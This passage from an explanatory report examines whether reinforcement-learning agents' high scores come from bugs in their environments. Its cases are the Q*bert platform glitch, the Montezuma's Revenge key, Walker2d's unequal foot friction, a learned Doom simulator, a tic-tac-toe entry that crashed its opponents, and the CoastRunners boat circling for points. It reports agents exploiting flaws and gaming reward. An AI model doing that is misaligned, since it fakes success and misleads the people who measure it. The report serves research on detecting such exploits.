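The last possibility, an error in how the score was counted, is easy to overlook. Atari Compendium notes that the Q\*bert score counter rolls over at 100,000 points. If the software had measured only the change in that counter, it would have recorded a loss of nearly 100,000 points at each rollover, and no game could have reached a million. Something must have kept a longer count, either in the console's memory or in the code around it, and an error there could have produced a huge score on its own. The code around the game does have bugs. In Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, the entry for May 2025 mentions "many, many bug fixes" to a new component that runs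 several Atari games at once.

Frame repetition can also mislead an investigator who tries to reproduce a result. An agent that holds each action for four frames makes about 15 decisions a second, at fixed intervals. A person with a joystick can make the same jumps in the same order and still miss the timing.

### What the Atari players established

Within days, the news reached AtariAge, a forum for players of old Atari consoles, where several players suspected the emulator. In a thread started by LS650 (2018), one asked whether the blinking platforms were just faulty emulation. In another, started by mckafka99 (2018) on 1 March, a player who had tried and failed to move after finishing the level wondered the same.

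Others remembered the glitch from real consoles. One had seen it often enough to know it was a bug in the game, but could never trigger it reliably. He thought it had to do with moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus while Coily was on the board. They shared these memories after the news, so the accounts are weak evidence on their own, but they suggest that some players already knew about the undocumented bug.

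On 28 March a poster called gsampson35 announced that "it's been found", meaning a way to trigger the bug rather than the code that caused it. When another poster asked for details, he explained that he had filmed himself producing the glitch on his own console. He had followed the evolved player's moves, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then started moving. In August, a poster was still hoping that someone would track down the cause.

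The glitch happens on the original hardware, with no emulator or research code involved, so the fault must be in the cartridge program. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also report in the conference version that the bug works on an original console. According to Atari Compendium, repeating the player's exact moves on either a console or Stella makes a red Coily appear, and the game then continues normally; the outcome depends on the slight pause before the first jump. This helps explain why a short random delay at the start could decide whether the network scored a million.

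The best explanation of the cause came more than two years later, in July 2020, from a poster called ChildOfCv in the thread that LS650 had started. It goes like this:

1. The program keeps a list of horizontal positions for the objects on the pyramid. The timer that counts down the end-of-level bonus is in the next place in memory.
2. Coily sometimes moves two squares in one jump. The program counts down through the stages of his jump, chooses his next square partway through, and moves him at the end. If something resets the count after he has chosen, he chooses again and moves twice. The end of a level resets the count.
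3. In the evolved player's sequence, the level ended with Q\*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above. A double move would put Coily in a seventh row, which the pyramid does not have.
4. The program then writes Coily's horizontal position past the end of the list, into the timer. The timer keeps receiving new values, never reaches zero, and the level never ends.

Programmers call this common error an out-of-bounds write. The theory explains why Coily has to be on the board and why the timing matters. Atari Compendium also reports garbled graphics when Q\*bert climbs to the top of the glitched pyramid, which might happen if the program were writing to the wrong places in memory. But ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not yet reproduced the glitch on a system that would let him watch the memory change. Recording the timer's value during the glitch would probably confirm or refute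 the theory.

There is good evidence for a bug in the cartridge program, but only a plausible guess about which instructions cause it. That evidence is enough to call the environment faulty under the bug test, provided everyone agrees that the level should have ended.

### The key that reappeared in Montezuma's Revenge

Another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, shows what can happen when nobody checks the layer. The player explores rooms, collects keys and treasure, and avoids traps. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from.

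Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent using one recorded game. They started the agent near the end of the recording and let it learn to finish from there. When at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recorded score for that stretch, they moved the starting point back a little, and they repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning. The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration.

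According to the page for OpenAI's *atari reset* code, the agent learned to "exploit a flaw in the emulator" to make a key reappear. By that description, the agent meets at least the first condition of the bug test. In Salimans and Chen's December 2018 paper, the agent instead uses "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". The key comes back because enough time has passed, and this lets the agent take a different route from the demonstration.

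The later version is more credible because the same team wrote it after more time with the result, and it gives a simple reason for the key's return. However, Salimans and Chen describe no test on a real console, so the correction rests on their word. Someone could check it by playing a real cartridge, leaving the key's room, and waiting to see whether the key comes back.

The claim also offered little evidence that the score depended on the bug. Both versions say that the agent beat the demonstration by picking up more diamonds, and they mention the key as an extra detail. Neither says how many points the key was worth. According to Atari Compendium's *MONTEZUMA'S REVENGE*, the cartridge does have a scoring glitch, which lets a player collect treasure without limit in the last room. But the agent's score of 74,500 is far below the million points this glitch can produce, and the catalogue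 has no entry for a reappearing key.

Salimans and Chen also tested their agent with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the player's choice and repeats the previous action. The score fell to 10,000. Even a drop this large isn't evidence of an exploit, because the test measures how much a policy depends on exact timing, and legitimate play in this game needs exact timing too. For example, a repeated action can ruin an ordinary jump over a skull.

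### What has changed in the test environment

According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, ALE has used sticky actions by default since version 0.5.0. With this setting, the environment repeats the previous action with a probability of 25% at each frame. The designers chose the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag.

Sticky actions address a weakness of Atari games as tests. The same actions always produce the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence without looking at the screen. With sticky actions, each change of action has only a 75% chance of taking effect on time. If a sequence needs 20 changes to happen at the exact frame, the chance that all of them do is about 0.3%. A glitch that needs a precisely timed series of jumps should therefore be much harder to learn. The only randomness that Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe in their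 Q\*bert games is the delay at the start.

Researchers can still turn sticky actions off, and many do. Since version 0.11, ALE has registered only two versions of each game, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*. The v5 version has sticky actions and holds each action for four frames. The NoFrameskip-v4 version has no sticky actions, and the documentation calls it the most popular environment. Atari scores from different papers may therefore come from environments that differ in how easily an agent can memorise a glitch.

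None of these changes alters the cartridge program, and the latest release, *ale-py 0.12.1* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2026), still runs the games on Stella. An agent that reacts to Coily's position on the screen, instead of replaying a fixed sequence, could probably still use the baiting trick, and with good enough timing it might also set off the blinking platforms.

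## Checking that the result depends on the bug

After an investigator finds a bug, the next step is to check whether the score depends on it. The answer can change during training. In *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, a user called abagaria describes a simulated four-legged robot that could pass through the walls of its maze. It rarely did so at first, but the learning algorithm rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it got through the walls more reliably as training went on. A late score may therefore depend heavily on the bug even if an early score hardly did, although the faulty code was the same throughout.

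### Measuring reliance

For a fixed policy, meaning one that has stopped learning, reliance is the share of the score that disappears when someone repairs the bug:

reliance = (score with the bug − score after repair) ÷ score with the bug

Suppose two agents each score 1,000 in the faulty environment. After the repair, the first scores 150, so its reliance is (1,000 − 150) ÷ 1,000 = 0.85. The second scores 960, so its reliance is 0.04. On these numbers alone, the first agent depends heavily on the bug and the second hardly at all.

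Both scores should be averages over many runs, with the same starting conditions before and after the repair. Even then, an average can combine runs that rely on the bug with runs that don't. The Q\*bert network probably got nearly all of its mean score from about eight of thirty games, so its reliance would be close to one in those games and close to zero in the others.

The formula also needs scores with a meaningful zero point. Many walking tasks give a robot a fixed number of points for every moment it stays upright. If that adds 1,000 points to both of the first agent's scores, they become 2,000 and 1,150, and its reliance drops to 0.425, although the repair still lowers its score by 850 points. Subtracting the score for standing still from both scores removes this distortion. Reliance can also be negative if the bug was lowering the policy's score, as the disabled motor presumably did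 for Moriarty and Miikkulainen's robot arm.

Repairing bugs one at a time can fail to reveal that a result depends on them. Suppose a scoring program accepts a wrong answer because of two bugs, either of which would be enough. Repairing only one leaves the score unchanged, so the measured reliance on each bug is zero, even though the answer scores only because of the bugs. If the score still looks implausible after a repair, the investigator should look for other bugs and then repair them all together.

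### Where to put the threshold

The bug test needs a threshold to give a yes or no answer. A threshold of 0.5 would mean that the bug supplies most of the score. That is easy to explain, but a policy at 0.49 is not importantly different from one at 0.51. Another option is to count any drop in score larger than the ordinary variation between runs. With enough runs, though, a drop of a tenth of a percent would count, and almost any policy that touches a bug would be classed as an exploit.

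A more useful threshold depends on the claim that the score supports. Suppose the second agent's 1,000 points beat a rival that scored 970 without using the bug. After the repair the agent scores only 960, so a reliance of 0.04 reverses the ranking. The first agent's 150 points might still be a record if nobody else had scored more than 100. The drawback is that the same policy can be an exploit for one claim and legitimate for another. Publishing the reliance and the scores before and after the repair at least lets readers apply their own threshold.

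### The checks, in order

An investigator should start by replaying the run, because a result that cannot be reproduced cannot be tested. MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robot-learning researchers use, behaves slightly differently from version to version because the order of its floating-point operations changes. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* therefore advises anyone who needs exact reproduction to keep the same simulator version and random seed.

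The investigator then looks for the moment when the score departs from normal. In a game, plotting the score over time beside some ordinary runs can show where the lines separate. In a physics simulation, that moment can be too brief to see. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot benchmark in which a can flew out of a basket. The can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one physics step, while the robot was not touching it. The engine had detected no overlap at one step, and at the next the can was inside the basket wall. This all happened before the camera took its next picture, so the footage does not show the cause. The paper's auditing tool, SIMUGUARD, records every physics step for this reason.

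SIMUGUARD then replays the episode exactly and reruns it with one simulation parameter changed to repair the fault. When the engine removed the overlap over several steps instead of one, the same recorded actions passed the benchmark's own success check. Here the fault had made the policy fail, but the procedure works equally well for a fault that raises the score.

Measuring a policy's reliance on a bug requires running the policy again with the bug fixed, so that it can choose its own actions in the changed situation. Replaying its recorded actions isolates what the engine did, but one small early difference can make the later actions fail, and the score would then be poor evidence about the policy.

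The repair should also change only the bug. Cheney's team made three changes to their soft-robot experiment. This was reasonable for getting on with the research, but it makes it hard to say how much each fault contributed. A hidden second change is worse. The maintainers of Ant, a MuJoCo environment with a four-legged robot, once compared versions with and without contact forces, which are measurements of how hard things press on the robot's body. They concluded that including these measurements hurt performance and switched them off by default. In Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of the later discussion, a maintainer concedes that this justification was wrong because the two versions had used different reward functions, and only one of them penalized the robot for contact.

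The last check is to run the policy in a second engine, which is especially useful when nobody can find or fix the faulty code. Engines often use different methods. Sims's simulator pushed overlapping bodies apart with penalty forces, whereas the engine that Taylor and Massey used treated contacts as constraints on the motion. A gain caused by one method's errors is unlikely to appear with the other.

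In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami built a version of Sims's system that could have made this check routine, because its physics engine was exchangeable. They name three open-source options: the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), Newton Game Dynamics and DynaMechs. They wanted this flexibility for software upgrades and for moving the system to other operating systems, and they ran the published experiments only in ODE. Those experiments evolved creatures to throw a block as far as possible. One creature spun the block with two arms before letting go, which carried it further along the ground after landing. That extra distance depends on how the engine computes friction and rolling, so a rerun in another engine would have helped show whether the result depended on ODE.

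A good score in the second engine is strong evidence that a policy doesn't rely on a bug. A bad score is weaker evidence that it does, because two engines differ in many ways, so it helps to have a diagnosis too. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports both a bad score and a diagnosis. It trained policies in simulators made of neural networks that had learned to predict a robot's motion from recordings. In the single-network simulators, the policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. The diagnosis was that the networks had no falls to learn from, because none of the 10,000 recorded rows showed one. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), policies that exploit a simulator's errors also fail badly in the real world.

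### A control for brittle policies

Some policies fail after any change to the environment, so a large drop in score after a bug fix does not prove that the policy relied on the bug. Salimans and Chen's agent lost most of its score in Montezuma's Revenge when the game sometimes repeated an action, even though no bug had been fixed.

Walking robots can be just as sensitive to altered physics. *MOBODY* (2025) compares eight methods for learning a policy when the physics differs from that of the training data. One of its tasks uses Walker2d, a flat, two-legged MuJoCo robot, with friction set to 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5. At 0.1 and 5, every method scored below 30 on the paper's normalised scale, while at 0.5, seven of the eight scored 45 or more. No bug was involved. The research aimed to cope with altered physics, so a frozen policy would probably do no better.

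The investigator therefore needs a control, which is to rerun the policy after a harmless change of about the same size as the repair. The formula gives 0.85 for the agent that fell from 1,000 to 150, whatever it scores in the control. If it still scores 930 after the harmless change, the bug very likely explains the drop. If it scores 180, the investigator has learned only that the agent cannot handle anything new.

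It is difficult to judge whether a harmless change is similar in size to the repair. One approach is to measure how far the repair shifts ordinary movements that never trigger the bug, then choose a harmless change that shifts them equally far, such as making the body slightly heavier. Some repairs hardly need a control. For example, if the new code runs only when two corners collide in a particular way, a policy that never uses that collision should get exactly the same score as before.

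### Rerunning and retraining

Retraining means starting the optimiser again in the repaired environment. It tests whether the optimiser can succeed without the bug, but not whether the original result depended on it. Suppose the old policy's score drops from 1,000 to 150 after the repair, and a newly trained policy reaches 990. The training method can do well without the bug, but the original score still depended on it. Likewise, the ordinary swimmers that Sims bred after his repairs are evidence that the task could be solved without exploiting bugs, but the earlier twitching swimmers still depended on them.

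A retrained policy also needs its own investigation, because a high score after retraining could depend on another, unnoticed bug. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hide-and-seek agents kept finding bugs in the physics simulator after the researchers had fixed an earlier one.

The GitHub discussion *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4* illustrates both methods, rerunning the old policy and training a new one. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes an object to a target. A user took a policy trained under MuJoCo 2.3.7 and ran it under later versions, and collisions stopped working from version 3.0.0 onwards. The maintainers proposed several corrected models of the arm and object, and the user tried them with the old policy. With one model the arm still sometimes went through the object, and with another it pushed the object very slowly. The slow pushing could have come from the new model or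 from a policy that no longer suited it, and a maintainer asked for an agent trained from scratch. Retraining made sense for people who wanted an environment that agents could learn in, but it would not help somebody judge the old agent's score.

### When everyone's results rest on the same flaw

Reliance on a bug is hardest to interpret when a whole field has trained agents on the same faulty code. One example is the MuJoCo environments in Gymnasium, a standard library of test tasks for reinforcement learning. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, and announces a fifth version that corrects several errors.

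One error gave the walker's feet different friction coefficients. A friction coefficient is the largest sideways force a foot can resist before it slips, divided by the force pressing it down. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* records that in versions 2 to 4 the left foot had a coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9, so the right foot slides less easily.

A Walker2d policy trained before the correction learned to walk with one slippery foot and would probably lose points in version 5. If the unequal friction is a bug, that policy could meet both conditions of the bug test, and so could much of the published work on Walker2d. This seems wrong, because adapting to the ground is part of learning to walk. The reliance formula cannot distinguish a policy that got its points from a flaw from one that merely adjusted to it, but retraining can help. If a new walker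 trained with equal friction on both feet scores about as well as the old ones did, high scores were possible without the flaw, even if the old walkers fall over when it is removed.

The Farama Foundation's overview of the MuJoCo environments says that training performance differs between versions 4 and 5, but that HalfCheetah, a running robot, behaves identically in both. The overview gives no scores and refers readers to a GitHub discussion for details.

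The maintainers' announcement does describe the effect of another correction, to the reward in Walker2d. The environment gives one point per step while the robot is "healthy", meaning that its torso is within a set range of heights and angles. The old code also gave the point for unhealthy steps. By default a run ends at the first unhealthy step, so the error could add at most one point to a run. For a policy that scores 4,000, the reliance is at most 0.00025. According to the announcement, however, correcting the reward leads to faster learning. Rerunning an old policy with the corrected reward would have barely changed its score, and only retraining could reveal the error's effect on learning.

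An error in Humanoid, a simulated person, could affect old scores more. The Farama Foundation notes that in version 4, Humanoid's penalty for heavy contact was always zero, so a policy lost no points for stamping its feet. The restored penalty can reach 10 points per step, twice the bonus for staying upright.

In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, pratikac reported that 84 of the 111 numbers describing the Ant robot's state were always zero because of the move to MuJoCo 2.0. One user asked whether anyone could still trust the papers that had used this set-up. Another replied that comparisons with older versions were pointless, but that comparisons between methods in the same environment were as valid as any others. This is a good defence if the flaw affects all the methods about equally. The first user worried that it might not, and that one algorithm could beat another only under the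 new version.

Suppose method A scores 5,000 with a reliance of 0.30 and method B scores 4,500 with a reliance of 0.05. Repairing the bug lowers A's score to 3,500 and B's to 4,275, which reverses their ranking. If both had a reliance of 0.30, A would stay ahead. When all methods share a flaw, the difference in reliance between them therefore matters more for ranking them than the level.

The Farama Foundation keeps version 4 available so that researchers can reproduce earlier results, which also makes these comparisons possible. It still releases some corrections as new versions. According to its *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026), the April release moved the Taxi environment to a new version because rain had not behaved as documented. Using two versions can cause confusion, though. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) lists version 5 of the walker as its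 standard choice but ran one of its comparison methods on version 4. It discloses this and explains that the right foot has more friction in the newer version. Running one frozen policy in both versions would show how much that difference affects its performance.

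## By what standard code is faulty

Whether the unequal friction of Walker2d's feet is a bug depends on how much friction each foot should have had, and nobody can learn that from the code. Code is faulty only by comparison with some standard, and the same code can be faulty by one standard but not by another.

What a single electronic gate computes can depend on how its voltages are interpreted. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If a high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND. If a high voltage stands for 0, it computes OR, because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses this example to explain a view that nothing fixes what a device computes until someone defines it. On this view, the gate cannot be a faulty AND gate or a faulty OR gate before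 then.

### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that, strictly speaking, software cannot malfunction. They distinguish two ways ordinary objects can malfunction. An object dysfunctions if it does its job less well than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

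A broken starter motor is worse than other motors of the same type, but copies of a program are all alike. If one copy fails because of a damaged disc or an overheated processor, the hardware is at fault, but if every copy fails, the design is at fault. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online, which included a file with the same name as the operating system's start-up file and left several thousand computers unable to start. They attribute the failure to the design because there was no normal copy of the update to compare the harmful ones with.

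They also imagine a programmer who wants to multiply two numbers but accidentally writes code that adds them. Every copy of the program then adds perfectly. They conclude that the programmer made an error but the program does not malfunction, because the right standard for it is now addition.

Taken literally, this would mean the bug test could never find a bug. But the programmer still typed the wrong symbol, as everyone can see because they know the program should have multiplied. Under this argument, the fault is in the program's design rather than its execution, and finding it still requires knowing what the designer wanted.

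de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject two assumptions behind the argument. One is that software engineers completely control what a machine does. The other is that software is a self-contained unit. Modern programs are too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and other programs help to create and run them. Performance can therefore vary in undesirable ways without a hardware failure or a design error.

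The Pusher robot arm's collisions stopped working after an engine upgrade, and the maintainers proposed new models of the arm and the object. One could reasonably blame either the engine or the old models, which fits de Haas and Houkes's view that questions about what failed and why generally have no single, clear answer.

### Five standards

The usual standard is a written specification. Turner (2018) writes in *Varieties of Correctness* that people say software contains mistakes or bugs when it does not conform to its specification. The library's poster was such a specification.

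However, a text does not become a specification just by describing a program. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) illustrates this with the definition of the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. If a team uses the definition as the specification for a program and the program gives a different answer, the team changes the program. Someone who finds an unfamiliar program on a scrap of paper might instead use the same definition as a guess about what the program computes. If the program gives a different answer, the finder changes the guess.

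When the code and documentation of a test environment disagree, its maintainers must decide which to treat as the standard. The Farama Foundation treated the documentation as a specification when it changed the Taxi environment to match the documented behavior of rain. The page that records the old friction values of Walker2d's feet only describes what the code contained, so the code's agreement with it does not show that the values were right.

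A specification can also be wrong for the task. Turner's examples of serious software errors include the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket. The inquiry board under Jacques-Louis Lions traced the crash to guidance code carried over from Ariane 4. The code was adequate for Ariane 4, where a certain number had always stayed small enough to fit in its place in memory, but the faster Ariane 5 made the number too large.

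Someone may also have altered the design. Primiero points out in *Design, Malfunction, Validity* that malware changes a system's design, so an infected system still complies with the altered design and technically does not malfunction. An investigator should therefore compare a program with the specification as it stood before the run.

When a program imitates a machine, the machine can be the standard. If the Stella emulator and a real Atari console behave differently, Stella is wrong. By this standard, the emulator was not at fault in the Q\*bert case, because the platforms also blink on the original hardware. Comparing the two cannot show whether the cartridge program has a bug, since the console runs the same program.

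If the laws of physics are the standard for simulated bodies, the code behind Sims's twitching swimmers and the hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes is faulty, but so is almost every simulator, because designers break those laws on purpose. Sims, for example, switched off gravity for his swimmers and replaced the water with a drag formula. A robot with one slippery foot, on the other hand, breaks no physical law, and the standard doesn't apply to a game about hopping between floating cubes.

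When people call something a bug, they probably come closest to meaning that the code doesn't do what its programmer intended. The Q\*bert programmer clearly didn't want a finished level to go on forever. In harder cases, the evidence of intention is memories and old comments in the code, and a programmer can have several intentions at once. Sims chose Euler integration, so each line of his program did what he wanted, but he also wanted realistic swimming.

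This standard brings back some of the uncertainty that the bug test was supposed to avoid. It is still narrower than asking what the people who set the task wanted, because in the library example only the volunteer's intention for the form would matter.

Finally, users can come to rely on what a program does. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law: with enough users, each observable behaviour of a system will have somebody depending on it, regardless of what its documentation specifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Buda and Primiero (2024) that gives users, sellers and lawmakers a part in deciding what counts as correct. It mentions Gmail's "resend" function as a specification that grew out of earlier incorrect design or use. By this standard, the unequal friction became part of Walker2d once many papers had used it, and the unstable engine worked well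 for Thomas Ray because he enjoyed it.

This table applies the standards to four cases from earlier in the report. "None" means that the standard does not settle the case.

| Case | Written rules | Reference machine | Physics | Programmer's intention | Users' reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert's blinking platforms | Faulty | Not faulty | None | Faulty | Keep it |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | None | None | Faulty | Faulty | None |
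| Walker2d's unequal friction | None | None | Not faulty | Faulty | Keep it |
| Riding on boxes in hide-and-seek | Not faulty | None | Faulty | Unclear | None |

In every case except the swimmers, the code is faulty by at least one standard and not by another. The best standard depends on what the score is supposed to show. Someone who claims that an algorithm plays the Atari cartridge well should compare the environment with a real console, bugs included. Someone who claims that a creature's way of swimming would work in water needs a simulator with accurate physics. An investigator should choose the standard before looking at the result, because with five available it is easy to find one that gives the preferred answer.

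### How software engineers decide

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, defines a defect in its standard 1044-2009 as an imperfection in a piece of work where the work does not meet its requirements or specifications and needs repair or replacement. The definition covers design documents as well as code, so a bad specification can itself be defective. Whether something needs repair is a decision about what to do. For example, the Farama Foundation chose to repair Walker2d's friction in version 5 and leave it alone in version 4.

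Even when a requirement is agreed, a tester has to know which output would meet it. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling, for a given input, the correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. An oracle is whatever supplies the answer. A pocket calculator can be the oracle for a program that adds two numbers. Simulators often have no equivalent, because people build them to find out things they don't know. For example, nobody could have told Sims how fast a particular creature made of blocks should swim.

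Metamorphic testing, one technique the survey covers, checks whether two answers are related as they should be, so it does not require a known correct answer. For example, a walking robot with two identical legs should move the same way if the legs swap roles. An investigator could take a recorded run in the old Walker2d, swap the starting positions and commands of the left and right legs, and run it again. If the legs match in every other respect, any difference in movement points to the friction, even if the investigator does not know what the friction should be. But the test relies on the assumption that the legs should match, and that assumption comes from someone's view of the robot. Barr and colleagues conclude that when automatic methods are not enough, the final oracle is a human, who may know about informal specifications, expectations and norms.

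People often disagree about what counts as a bug. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, examined 7,401 reports from the bug trackers of five open-source Java projects, including the search library Lucene and the web server Tomcat. Users and developers report problems in a bug tracker and give each report a category. Developers had already fixed all the reported problems in the study, so the researchers could compare each report's category with the repair.

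Herzig read every report and sorted it by a fixed set of rules. The 3,093 reports that Herzig thought were in the wrong category then went to Just, who reread them without seeing Herzig's new category. They disagreed on 340 and settled those together. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% turned out to be something else, ranging from 24.9% to 40.8% across the five projects. The largest named groups were improvements to existing functions (9.0% of the reports filed as bugs), changes to documentation (5.1%) and new features (3.9%). Another 13.0% were miscellaneous tasks, such as work on test cases. Only 2.8% of the feature requests and 2.3% of the improvement requests were really bugs.

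The paper says that the two readers agreed on 94% of the reread reports, but they disagreed on 340 of 3,093, which makes it 89%. Herzig and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because nobody reread the reports that Herzig had left in place. Any mistakes he overlooked there would raise the true figures, but Just read only reports already under suspicion, which may have made him readier to move them and so inflated the figures.

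The rules matter more than either point. Under one of them, a request to bring an existing feature into line with its specification or documentation is an improvement, but under the IEEE definition the same mismatch would be a defect. This rule can account for at most 9 of the 33.8 percentage points, because all improvements make up only 9. So even if this rule were reversed, about a quarter of the reports filed as bugs would still be something else.

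Herzig and colleagues suspect that users, who know less than developers about what was built, call any unwelcome surprise a bug. The person who files a report chooses its category, many trackers select "bug" by default, and developers rarely correct it afterwards. A "bug" label in a simulator's tracker is therefore weak evidence for the bug test until someone has read the discussion and the fix. The proportion of mislabeled reports may be quite different for simulators, because the study covered Java libraries.

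### Bugs and approximations

Physics engines approximate by design, so their results are always slightly wrong. A coarse time step may be a documented choice that keeps the simulation fast, and it would be odd to call that a bug.

The line between the two can depend entirely on the design. Many engines avoid plain Euler integration and use a close relative called semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the body:

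- new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration
- new position = old position + h × new velocity

Once a program has calculated the acceleration, the two methods differ only in the order of two lines. But for the idealised weight on a spring, the reordered version keeps the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv constant, so the energy cannot grow without limit. With ω = 20 and h = 0.01, the energy of a weight that starts with 200 joules stays between about 182 and 222 joules. Under plain Euler, it doubles about every 0.18 seconds.

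Suppose a programmer who wants semi-implicit Euler mistakenly updates position before velocity. That is a bug, but the same lines would not be a bug in a program whose design specifies plain Euler. A simulated creature that gained free energy by twitching would gain the same amount in both programs.

A shorter time step can separate some approximations from mistakes. The error from such an approximation shrinks towards zero as the step gets shorter, but the error from a wrong sign in the drag formula does not. By this measure, the energy leak that powered Sims's swimmers was an approximation. If approximations don't count as bugs, this famous simulator exploit did not rely on a bug. But if every approximation counts, every engine is faulty at every step, and the first condition of the bug test excludes nothing.

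Floridi and colleagues offer a way between these positions. They ask why an oven that scorches the kitchen floor is misfunctioning but a car that pollutes is not. They suggest that the oven's damage is avoidable, because comparable ovens cook without it at no extraordinary cost. For a long time, this was not true of the pollution from petrol cars. They add that the verdict on cars may change as clean ones become widely available.

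On this view, the energy leak was a fault, because Sims could use a better integration method, and apparently did. The time step that Taylor and Massey kept is more like the car, since a shorter one would have slowed their experiments. The same time step would be a fault on a computer fast enough to run a shorter one with little delay, so an approximation can become a bug without anyone changing the code.

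It also helps to ask which movements an approximation was good enough for. Sims's swimmers and Feldt's brake controllers both gained by leaving the range in which a calculation was reliable. In both cases the researchers had accepted an approximation for ordinary use, but not necessarily whatever an optimiser could get out of it outside that range. This seems the most useful standard for physics engines, though it works best when somebody has written the range down.

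### Simulators that learn from data

Some simulators have no rules written by a programmer. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded random play in a task based on the shooting game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs and scores by surviving. They trained one neural network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and another to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. Together the networks simulated the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside this simulation.

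The controller found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing, and sometimes its movements made a fireball disappear as it began to form. When the imitation was set to be nearly predictable, the controller survived for more than 2,000 of a possible 2,100 steps on average. In the real game it lasted fewer than 200, about as long as a player that moved at random. By the reliance formula, about 0.9 of the score came from the imitation's errors.

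No line of the code was wrong: the program multiplied its numbers correctly, and training adjusted them as it should. Nobody had written a rule about fireballs that the networks could break. The learned game is clearly faulty only when compared with the real game, which serves as the reference machine. In Turner's terms, the learned game is a theory of the real one, so a mismatch between them is a reason to change the learned game.

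Repairing a learned simulator is also different from fixing a bug, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator more random, so that the controller could not rely on any particular error. With a suitable amount of randomness, the controller scored lower in the simulator but survived for more than 1,000 steps in the real game. When they added too much, the simulator became too hard to learn from, and the score in the real game fell again.

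The learned simulators for legged robots, whose training data contained no falls, had the same kind of fault. The reference was a physics simulator, which is itself an approximation, so its accuracy is also open to question. The policies fell in every test in the physics simulator, so its inexactness hardly matters in this case, but a small difference between the two simulators could come from an error in either one.

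For learned simulators, the first condition of the bug test has to cover errors in what a network has learned as well as errors in code. Otherwise, a controller that makes fireballs vanish would count as playing legitimately.

### When the bug is in the opponent

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which the faulty code is easy to find but belongs to the opposing programs. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at UT Austin wrote programs that competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry used evolution, and its way of representing moves allowed it to play on extremely distant squares. It evolved to make such a move right away, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

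A program that stored the board as a grid would need a million million squares to record a move a million squares across and a million squares up. At one byte per square, that is about a terabyte, far more memory than a desktop computer had in 1997. A program that kept a list of the moves played would have needed to store only two more numbers.

The evolved player broke none of the written rules. The board was infinite, so the distant square was legal, and a program that crashed lost. The fault was in the opponents' code, which could not handle every legal move. But whether this counts as a bug depends on the standard. The rules that Herzig and colleagues used would classify excessive memory use as a bug if it came from a defect, but only as a request for improvement if it came from an inefficient algorithm. The students might have called their growing grid an inefficient algorithm.

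The evolved player's wins still count as exploits under the bug test. The player acts on its opponents, so they are part of its environment. The wins also depended on the crash, because placing a stone a million squares from the others wastes a turn against an opponent that doesn't crash.

The wins are good evidence that the program could beat the other entries, which is what the tournament measured, but poor evidence that it had evolved the ability to play five-in-a-row. Competitors in most games may take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, and a chess player whose opponent runs out of time has still won. The organisers could have stopped the trick by limiting the size of the board, but that would have added a rule rather than fixed a bug, because the infinite board was part of the specification.

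## Why the test misses the looping racing boat

The tic-tac-toe player depended on faulty code in its opponents, but nobody has pointed to any faulty code in the case of the CoastRunners boat. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, is the original account. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems on racing games. Most people would say that the goal of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and making progress round the course earns nothing directly. The team assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and trained the agent on the score.

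The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players. The agent had learned well, because circling earned a higher score, and therefore more reward, than completing the course in the normal way could.

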